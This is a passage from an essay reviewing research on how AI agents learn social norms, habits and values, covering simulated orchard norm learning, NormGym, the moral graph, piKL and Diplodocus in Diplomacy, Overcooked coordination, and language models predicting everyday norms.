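The experiments take place in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster where more apples are left around them. The river gets dirtier over time, which slows regrowth unless an agent cleans it. In the first experiment, three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations, including a duty for farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. A fourth agent started by giving every possible norm a low probability and had 300 steps to learn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times.

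The learner picked up most of the five norms in that time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps needed by model-free agents, which adjust their behaviour to rewards and punishments without a model of the world. They took that figure from earlier work and did not compare the two kinds of agent in the same orchard. Their learner also started with a good model of the orchard and a list of candidate rules that included the right ones. These advantages may well explain most of the gap, but in a way that supports their case, because a newcomer who already knows what sort of thing a norm is has much less to learn.

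The learner was far worse at rejecting norms that didn't exist. In the table, a norm counts as accepted once the learner gave it a probability of at least 95%.

| Norms in force | Share of these that the learner believed in by the end | Share of its beliefs that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

The learner mistook some facts about the orchard for norms. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted, when in fact the cleaners never let it get that dirty. It also collected near-duplicates, such as rules about 30% and 40% pollution, because it updated the probability of each norm separately and so couldn't account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another. It missed a real norm too, giving the farmers' duty to pay a probability of only 40%. Farmers had to chase the cleaners around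 the orchard to hand over the apples, and the learner treated this difficulty as evidence that no such duty existed.

With all five norms in force, the group earned more reward and fewer fields dried up. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms outlive the agents who know them. There were six agents, two in each of three roles, and as each one died, a newcomer who knew none of the norms replaced it. Over three generations, the ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The group forgot its obligations, and even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also redrew their norms every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway and left the next generation little to observe.

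In the last experiment, nobody knew any norms at the start. Three learners tried out rules and watched one another. Their beliefs differed early on, but by the end of 300 steps they agreed on several norms, many of which benefited nobody. The average belief rose gradually, while the geometric mean, which stays low if even one learner is unconvinced, rose sharply later on. (If two learners give a norm 99% and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 66% and the geometric mean is 21%.) Each learner assumed that the others knew the norms for certain, which probably helped them agree, because they mistook one another's experiments for knowledge.

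### Telling norms from quirks

An agent that learns norms from what people do can learn false ones. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies the same kind of rule learning to medicine and adds an outside check, "practice verification", because agents might otherwise learn useless or irrational norms.

Sanctions should also help an agent tell norms from habits. People scold someone who breaks a norm, but they seldom mind if a stranger doesn't share their habits. Two tests from 2026 suggest that language models make poor use of this difference. Both tests use invented norms so that a model can't rely on norms it learned in training.

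*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that has one of 50 arbitrary norms. For example, everyone might have to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the newcomer has to run errands in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. The paper tests seven language models in this role, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best finished its errands without breaking the norm 55.3% of the time. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after getting a red X themselves, but they learned little from seeing others get one, and further training hardly improved this. That is a serious weakness, because the advantage of a shared norm is that one can learn it from other people's mistakes.

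*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference between norms and habits more directly. A newcomer joins a group of AI agents discussing exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" for "because". Newcomers that only remembered past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm. They did much better with an added component that worked out the norm and edited their messages to fit.

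Wynn and colleagues then gave some members of the group personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best copied the most. When answers were limited to 200 words and the quirks were long-winded, such as opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

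Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method has some protection against mistaking one agent's quirk for a norm, because the behaviour of all the other agents counts as evidence against it. It has no such protection when everybody shares the habit. An agent could test whether a shared habit is a norm by not following it and seeing whether anyone objects, but in a real community this would sometimes mean being rude on purpose.

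### What pointless rules are for

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that it would be a mistake to build an agent that ignores rules with no apparent use. They call a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and they find that silly rules make a system of norms more robust, because people can use them to check whether the group still enforces its rules.

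Suppose a newcomer to a village wants to know whether her neighbours would act against a thief. Thefts are rare, so she could wait years to find out. But somebody breaks the village's rule about hats every week. Villagers who enforce their rules scold the offender 80% of the time, and villagers who have stopped caring scold 20% of the time. If she starts with even odds and sees three scoldings in three weeks, the odds become 64 to 1 that the village still enforces its rules.

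Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the work to reinforcement learning and reports that groups with silly rules maintained their size better after a shock to members' confidence in enforcement, provided the silly rules placed little burden on members. The benefit depends on the same people enforcing both kinds of rule. In an office with a strict dress code and rampant fraud, a newcomer who judged enforcement by the dress code would be badly misled.

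An agent that looks only for goals has trouble with a silly rule, and might conclude that the villagers care deeply about hats. Heitzig and Potham's agent has trouble too, because it follows norms only as a by-product of preserving people's power. It would recognize the hat rule's purpose only if its human model included what villagers conclude from one another's scoldings.

### Roles and negotiated standards

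In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against what they call the preferentist approach, which treats people as roughly maximising a reward function and asks AI systems to satisfy their preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A woman deciding between a job abroad and staying near her sick father may have no ranking of the two until she has thought it over. An agent that fitted a reward function to her past choices would rank them anyway.

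In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A robot barista, for example, would serve the next person in the queue, even if somebody further back wanted coffee more. It wouldn't have to compare how much each person wanted coffee, which is an advantage because nobody knows how to do that reliably.

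The proposal fits a personal assistant less well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that such an assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. But a good assistant finds out what its employer is trying to do, so it still has to model goals. Negotiating norms is also difficult, because a bare majority could agree on a norm that exploits everyone else, and requiring unanimity might prevent any agreement.

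In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues give a related account, suggesting that people often choose by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, without comparing rewards. On this account, the woman in the café queues because she is a customer and customers queue. A modeller who explained her choice by a reward would be citing something that played no part in it.

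### Why norms may be too thin

A function that returns 1 or 0 records which behaviour breaks a norm, but not why anyone minds. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want agents to use "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and their reasons. (Zhi-Xuan worked on both projects, and the newer paper recommends norm-augmented Markov games as one useful component.) The "stack" runs from individual users up through companies and markets to governments. They worry that values get lost as they pass from one level to the next. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform and then quarterly revenue for investors.

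Proponents of this view reject two simpler representations. A utility function doesn't represent reasons, so it describes a man who puts his career before his family in the same way whether he is ambitious or under pressure. Plain text can express reasons, but it can also express slogans, and it leaves too much open to interpretation. If an AI is told to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the material without them.

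A thick model restricts what can count as a value or norm, while leaving people free to decide which ones to hold. For instance, a rule might count as a norm only if a community practises or accepts it. A new value might count as an improvement on an earlier one only if it corrects an error or omission in the earlier one. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

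For Heitzig and Potham, this goes in the wrong direction. They want their agent to depend on as little semantic understanding as possible, and a thick model demands even more of it than a list of customs does. To record that someone queues out of respect for the people ahead of her, an agent has to know what respect is. (Heitzig is nevertheless a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*.)

### The moral graph

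*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports the most substantial experiment with thick values. The participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters used. The participants said what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they themselves pay attention to in similar choices.

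Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and regards as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. If someone is picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, looking for one that allows the intimacy they want reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only a means. GPT-4 summarised participants' values on cards, which they could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started from slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

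To compare the values, the researchers then had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers identified the leading values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which passes credit along the arrows. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges C wiser than A, both judgements count in C's favour.

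The process left 89.1% of participants feeling well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Participants also chose values that others had written for a different question about as often as values written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which suggests that the cards were not tied to one situation. The value "informed autonomy" was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though this is only one value on one question.

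The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and could measure it by showing other participants equally good stories about the opposite change. The results also don't show how a chatbot trained on the graph would behave, or whether people outside the United States would agree on as much. The method can't resolve cases where people's interests simply conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues also had to ignore the one small cycle in the graph, in which the judgements of wisdom led back to where they started.

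The moral graph is built by asking people what they value, which avoids the third view's problem of recovering values from behaviour alone. But this method makes its own normative assumption that what people say after a guided conversation has more authority than what they do or the slogans they started with.

### Bad norms and frightened people

An agent that learns norms from behaviour will learn unjust ones as easily as good ones. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's update, a norm becomes more probable when people comply with it, whether or not anyone benefits. They note that internal penalties like those of their agents help stabilise inefficient and even harmful norms.

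Some norms may persist even though nobody wants them. The landlords in the background section were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they underestimated how many other landlords were. If they had followed what they thought was the custom and turned couples away, an agent watching them would have inferred a prohibition. By obeying it, the agent would have given the landlords more evidence for their mistaken belief.

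Edelman and colleagues would deal with bad norms by keeping track of reasons. In a model that contains only preferences, they argue, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change in ranking. A model that includes reasons can connect the change to more general principles, such as universal dignity. But somebody still has to judge which reasons are good, the same sort of judgement that the third view requires about mistakes.

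Norms that people follow from fear are harder to detect. One woman queues because she thinks it is right, and another because she is afraid someone will shout at her. Both would rather wait than go to the free counter, so the Boltzmann formula predicts the same behaviour and the agent infers the same norm. An assistant should treat them differently, since the second woman might be glad of a way round the queue. The agent could compare what people do when others can and can't see them, but the people with the most to fear may never feel sure that nobody is watching.

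Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments. They point out that it would be both evidence that a norm exists and a motive for complying with it. An agent that complies only to avoid punishment can be fragile, as a simulated car in *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) illustrates. The car uses active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers, while limiting its uncertainty about what it will observe.

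The car has to decide whether to move into the right-hand lane. By law, it must stay in its lane if the line is solid, but make way for an emergency vehicle. Constant and colleagues represent the law as a context that changes the car's preferences. Its preference for reaching the right-hand lane is normally mild but becomes strong in an emergency. It always prefers not to be honked at, and it expects other drivers to honk if it crosses a solid line.

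| Line | No siren | Siren |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid | Stays in its lane | Crosses, and other drivers honk |
| Dashed | Crosses, with low confidence | Crosses, with growing confidence |
| Solid, then dashed | Waits for the dashed line | Crosses while the line is still solid |

In a seventh condition the siren starts partway through, and the car waits a little longer before it crosses. The car's choices are sensible, but Constant and colleagues wrote the rules and preferences by hand, so the simulation shows how an agent might represent a conflict between norms but not how it would learn one. They suggest that a similar agent could observe people to learn local customs, such as how strictly pedestrians obey a red light when the road is empty.

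The car obeys the solid line only because of the honking. Its only other preference is for the right-hand lane, so if drivers stopped honking, it would have no reason to wait. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would follow a norm even if no one punished violations, because their penalty for breaking it is internal. They would therefore follow norms more reliably than the car does, including bad norms.

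### New situations and the purpose of a rule

Constant and colleagues anticipated the siren, but designers can't anticipate everything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the warning in Anthropic's constitution for its AI models that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Rules make an agent's behaviour easier to predict and check, but judgement adapts better to new cases.

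*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) combines the two by treating a rule as the stored result of earlier reasoning about what people would agree to, such as imagining them bargaining or asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The agent can save effort by following the rule in familiar cases and return to the reasoning when circumstances change. For example, an agent that knows why a sign reserves a road for emergency vehicles can work out that the sign may no longer apply once the emergency is over. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan similarly recommend that future agents rely on learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones.

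AI researchers have argued online about how much of a norm's purpose an agent needs to understand. An agent might follow only the letter of its norms, or it might also fill in the terms that people leave unstated. It might also act on the purpose behind a norm, and revise the norm where it fails that purpose.

Defenders of filling in the unstated terms think it would help a great deal, because almost every role people might give an AI system carries unspoken limits on gaining power. The system could learn these limits from how people behave and what they judge acceptable, which they expect to be simpler than learning everybody's preferences. People would still decide how the norms change, but the system could point out conflicts between rules or suggest revisions.

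Critics reply that norms work only because the people who follow them have human habits, morals and limitations. For example, anyone may write to a politician, and this is harmless partly because a good letter takes a person an hour to write. An agent that sends a million good letters in an afternoon breaks no rule, and it can't look to human practice for guidance because no human could do the same. To see what is wrong, it has to understand what the letters are for, which the critics say is much the same work as trying to learn human values directly.

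The critics are more convincing wherever an agent can do things that no person could. The defenders have a stronger case in the café, where a robot can join the queue without a theory of fairness. But even there, a robot would need to understand something about the purpose of queueing if a customer sent ten of them to stand in line for her.

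## Does what people usually do show what they want?

An agent can learn a default policy from records of human behaviour without anyone listing people's habits and customs. The usual method is behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict what people did in each recorded situation. This is enough to predict behaviour, but not to tell what people want. For example, whether café customers' queuing shows that they like to queue depends on how habit and choice combine. If an agent makes the wrong assumption about how they combine, watching people for longer will not correct it.

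### Two ways to add a habit

The café example used the mixture from Heitzig and Potham, in which the woman acts from habit on some visits and chooses by her goal on the others. The alternative is a weighting, in which habit and value both affect every choice:

π(a) = π⁰(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ) / Σ π⁰(a′) × exp(Q(a′) / λ)

Here π⁰ is the default policy, Q(a) is the value of action a, and λ is the strength of her habit. When λ is large she does what she usually does, and when it is close to zero she takes the best action. If π⁰ makes every action equally likely, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ.

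Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) derive this form in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* by assuming that a player wants a high reward but incurs a penalty for departing from a default policy learned from human games. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They call the method piKL.

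The two forms differ most when a lot is at stake. Suppose the woman's habit is to queue 95% of the time, but her train is about to leave and the free counter is worth 10 more to her. In a mixture with a weight of 0.8 on habit, she still queues 76% of the time. In the weighting with λ = 1, she queues less than once in a thousand visits. The mixture suits someone who hasn't noticed the counter, while the weighting is better for someone who has noticed it but is reluctant to use it.

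### Custom misread as liking

Suppose the weighting is true, but the agent ignores habit and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ. Taking logarithms of the weighting gives

log π(a) = Q(a) / λ + log π⁰(a) + constant

The agent tries to explain the same behaviour by value alone. Writing Q̂ for the value it infers, it assumes that

log π(a) = Q̂(a) / λ + constant

Setting the two equal and multiplying by λ gives

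Q̂(a) = Q(a) + λ × log π⁰(a) + constant

The constants are the same for every action, so they don't affect comparisons. The agent therefore adds the logarithm of the habit to the value. With λ = 1 and habits of 95% for the queue and 5% for the counter, it overstates the value of the queue relative to the counter by ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

The agent will infer that a woman who doesn't care where she orders prefers the queue by 2.94 units. If she actually prefers the counter by 2 units, she still queues on 72% of her visits, and the agent infers that she prefers the queue by 0.94 units. Watching more visits only makes the agent more certain of this.

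### Liking written off as habit

An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A woman with no habit might value the queue 2.94 more than the counter because she meets her neighbours there. With λ = 1, she would also queue 95% of the time. An agent that attributes this to a 95% habit will conclude that she doesn't care which one she uses, and may try to help by sending her to the counter.

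An agent can easily mistake preferences for habits if it clones its default policy, π⁰, from people's behaviour. If it learns π⁰ from a customer's own past visits, π⁰ already matches her behaviour, so the agent infers that she values everything equally. If it learns π⁰ from other customers, it can detect only how she differs from them. Suppose 99% of customers order coffee and 1% order hot water. A default policy cloned from their orders already predicts this split, so an agent that uses it to infer values will conclude that the typical customer likes hot water as much as coffee.

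The agent can't distinguish the two explanations by observing behaviour in one setting, because that behaviour reveals only the sum of Q(a) / λ and log π⁰(a). It needs to see what happens when one term changes and the other doesn't. The table shows the weighting, with λ = 1, for a woman who queues purely from habit and for one who queues purely because she likes it.

| Situation | Chance she queues if it is all habit | Chance she queues if it is all liking |
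| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual café | 95% | 95% |
| The counter offers a discount worth 2 units | 72% | 72% |
| A place where nobody has a custom of queuing | 50% | 95% |
| A queue twice as long, if liking grows with time spent in it | 95% | 99.7% |

The best way to tell the two women's motives apart is to observe them where the custom doesn't exist, provided that they haven't brought the habit with them. Changing the incentives helps only if it changes the thing a woman is thought to like. A discount at the counter changes both women's behavior equally, so it shows how strongly they respond to value but not why they queued.

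Discounts are more informative if the mixture is true. As the discount grows, the share of visits on which she queues falls from a high level to a lower one that reflects pure habit. The discount at which the share is exactly halfway between those levels equals the amount by which she preferred the queue. An experimenter therefore has to know which form is true to interpret the result, although a very large discount would help identify it.

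The agent could also ask her, "Would you rather I fetched it from the counter?" Asking takes almost no effort, but it relies on the normative assumption that her answer counts for more than her habit.

### What agents miss when they learn alone

People's habits can be poor evidence of what they want and still be essential to know when working with them. Much of the evidence for this comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what an ally expects of them.

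In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, using games against copies of itself and no human games. In a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% of the points over 26 games. The result was very different in the seven-player game, where an equal share of the points is 14.3%.

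| One player | Against six copies of | Average share of the points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot, an agent based on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot didn't do well against DORA, so DORA isn't simply a weak player. The last two rows are stronger evidence, since even agents trained by the same method couldn't work together. The agents from each training run had apparently learned their own conventions, and nothing in the rules or scoring favours one set over another.

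The piKL agents keep to human conventions in the game Diplomacy because their planning includes a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human games. Jacob and colleagues found that with the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.1, such an agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA, an agent trained without human games, favoured the same order as the human player only 29.1% of the time.

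Accounting for planning as well as habit improved predictions of chess players' moves. Adding search to a model trained to imitate human moves raised its accuracy only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100, but from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900. These gains are small, but they suggest that stronger players' moves reveal more about their goals.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same weighting during training as well as play. Its agent, Diplodocus, gives each simulated player a random λ because some people stick to custom more than others. It predicts that other players will be conventional, but uses a low λ for its own moves so that it can plan more freely.

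The test was a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to human games | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some simulated players less bound by custom | 26% | 3 |
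| BRBot | Trained to play well against a clone of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between DORA and the others is harder to explain by luck. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Later in 2022, Meta used the same kind of anchoring in Cicero, an agent that negotiated with people in English.

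These results strongly support the claim that default policies contain conventions. They are not evidence about whether conventions show what people want, because the researchers knew that the players wanted supply centres.

### Cooking with a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, earlier found a similar pattern in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each onion soup they serve. They explain that self-play succeeds in chess but not here because an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent in a competitive game, while a partner's mistake hurts both players in a cooperative one.

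Researchers trained a model to imitate human players, using about 16 recorded games from each of five kitchens in a cooking game, and then trained an agent to work with that model. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. One self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot and waited beside it while its human partner filled the bottom one. Others kept going round the kitchen in one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way.

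Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the clone helped simply by being erratic, which would have forced the agent to cope with more situations, because agents trained with a varied population of computer partners did no better than agents trained by self-play. But *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, and in one kitchen it scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. So an agent may not need to know the human custom in advance if it has practised with enough alternatives.

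A varied set of partners still needs to include people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with partners who all pursued the highest score had learned several ways of making onion soup, but not that somebody might not want it. It ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

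A clone also keeps behaving as people did in the recordings, whatever the agent does. Yu and colleagues give the example of a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. If the AI assumes that the person will always take the nearby hydrant, it makes the long trip to the extinguisher itself. But if she would change course when she saw the AI heading for the hydrant, they could finish sooner. Her usual behavior depends partly on how her partners tend to act.

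### Learning one person's habits

Cloning needs recordings from the setting in question. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows how an agent can learn someone's habits without such recordings. Its example is a commuter who has taken route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. If the agent already knows what she values and assumes Boltzmann rationality, it still predicts B on the fifth day, because the formula treats each day's choice as independent of her earlier ones.

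Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. The agent starts by assigning higher probability to policies with higher J(π), then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person.

In a simplified version, everyone has a usual route and takes it on 90% of days. The agent starts out 90% sure that her usual route is B, so it gives her an 18% chance of taking A on the first day. Each day she takes A multiplies the odds that A is her usual route by nine. After four days on A, the odds are 729 to 1, and the agent gives her about a 90% chance of taking A on the fifth day.

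In recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted their moves no better than chance. The new method did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. It also produced better partners than Boltzmann rationality, though only in tests with simulated people.

With this method, the agent can recognise a habit because it already knows the reward. If it didn't know what the commuter valued, four days on route A could equally mean that she likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that better predictions will lead to better inferences about rewards, but they leave that to future work.

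### Scripts, hints and right of way

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes habits easier to inspect by representing a person as a short computer program, such as "wait for the green light, then go". A language model writes many candidate programs from a record of someone's actions, and the method uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predict those actions. In a grid world, it predicted people's next moves better than behavior cloning or a form of inverse planning, and about as well as human observers did.

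After watching a scripted character for 20 steps, the method could also use its programs to predict the character's behaviour in a new layout, and it did so better than rival methods. This weakens one argument for the second view, which is that an agent needs to know people's goals to predict their behaviour when circumstances change. A good description of a habit can also predict behaviour in new circumstances. But the people in the study were following scripts that the researchers had given them, and human observers were still much better than the method at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner. The method also does not infer what people want.

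*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures how much information a custom carries. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. For each card played, it calculates the chance of failure for a player who takes every hint literally. The "convention gap" is how much lower the actual failure rate is than these chances predict.

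In 425 human games, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than a literal reading of the hints predicted, against 21.7 points for the most convention-reliant of the agents studied. People and agents differed most when a player acted on a hint about a different card. After colour hints of this kind, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates was 61 points for people and 14 for the agents. Some of the gap could come from partners choosing to hint at cards that are safe to play, but that can't easily explain the gap after hints about other cards.

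Hanabi players all want a high score, so knowing their goal doesn't tell an agent what a hint means. This supports Heitzig and Potham's view that much of the meaning comes from customs and expectations. But following conventions is different from playing well. Those agents averaged 24.2 points, while the people averaged 18.5.

Custom can also be a bad guide to how people would like things to go. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car, and each tried to cross first without colliding. They compared the encounters that went well with those that went badly, rather than copying them all. In the good ones, it became clear early which player would give way, and the player with the better starting position usually went first.

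An agent built on these principles scored 43% more with people than people scored with each other. An agent that copied everything people did would also have learned their hesitations and crashes. But choosing which behaviour to learn from requires a measure of success, which the researchers supplied here through the scoring rules.

### Habits people would rather not have

The main objection to default policies is that people dislike many of their own habits. A man who checks his phone throughout dinner may wish he didn't. An assistant that gives weight to what he usually does will keep sending him notifications during dinner, and if it mistakes the habit for a preference, it will treat them as what he wants.

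Defenders of custom can reply that it stores information no individual could state. Nobody gave Diplodocus a list of the conventions human players use to choose which attack to support, and few players could have written one, but the agent found the conventions in the records. This is a good reply, but some customs are easier to state. Hanabi players publish and teach their conventions, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tests a language model that can consult them while writing a program to play the game.

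The objection and the reply are mostly about different kinds of habits. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if only one person changed. A Diplomacy player who ignores the usual conventions loses her allies, and a driver who switches to the other side of the road has an accident. The man who stops checking his phone loses very little. An agent has good reason to respect a habit that other people rely on, even if nobody can explain it, and much less reason to protect one that affects only the person who has it.

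The test doesn't show that a shared custom is fair. In Yang and colleagues' game, cars tended to go first even when neither side had a better starting position, and the rules penalised pedestrians more heavily for a collision. A lone pedestrian who refused to give way would take a serious risk, so the custom passes the test. But pedestrians as a group might well prefer a different custom, and recordings of them stepping back wouldn't show that preference.

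An agent can predict a custom without endorsing it. Diplodocus did this by ascribing one λ to other players and using another for itself. Similarly, an assistant could leave the screen dark even when it expected the man to reach for his phone, if it had other evidence that he wanted to stop.

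## Do language models already hold the norms and goals an agent needs?

Behavioural cloning needs recordings, and nobody has recorded most of the places where an assistant might work. Language models learn from text, which covers far more of them. People write about queues and funerals, and about habits they wish they could drop. Heitzig and Potham (2025) state that systems based on language models "already understand" social norms. If they are right, an agent could query a language model for the parts of the human model that Heitzig and Potham consider most meaningful.

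### The contest behind the claim

Heitzig and Potham support the statement with one citation, *The Concordia Contest* (2024), a proposal for a competition between language-model agents at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The proposal contains no results because nobody had competed yet. The contest's main aim was to build a community of researchers, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), four months after Heitzig and Potham's paper.

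Concordia is a program that runs text role-playing games. Each agent writes what it intends to do, and a software Game Master decides what happens and keeps score. The contest used five games. In one, friends try to agree on a pub, but some pubs turn out to be closed. In the others, merchants haggle over prices, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Some scenarios put a single contest agent among players who all followed a pattern the organisers had chosen, to test whether the agent would notice the pattern and fit in.

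Twenty-five teams entered. All their agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it, for instance to give it a memory. In scenarios the teams hadn't seen, the average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills they expected it to need. An agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario had the label "convention following", and the same was true for each of the labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

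Taken at face value, these results count against Heitzig and Potham's claim, but the evidence is weak. The organisers' description applies the convention label to only one of the five games, the reality show, so it is hard to separate the effect of conventions from whatever else makes that game difficult. No people took part, and the other players were programs written by the organisers and the best teams. An agent could also know pub etiquette well and still score badly because it lost track of what it was doing, which Smith and colleagues list among the common failures. Testing whether language models understand human norms requires comparison with human judgements.

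### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict how appropriate people find everyday behaviour. The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, with about 40 people rating each scenario. They then asked language models to estimate the average ratings.

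GPT-4.5 differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76), GPT-5 (0.81) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.87) were each closer than at least 98% of the people.

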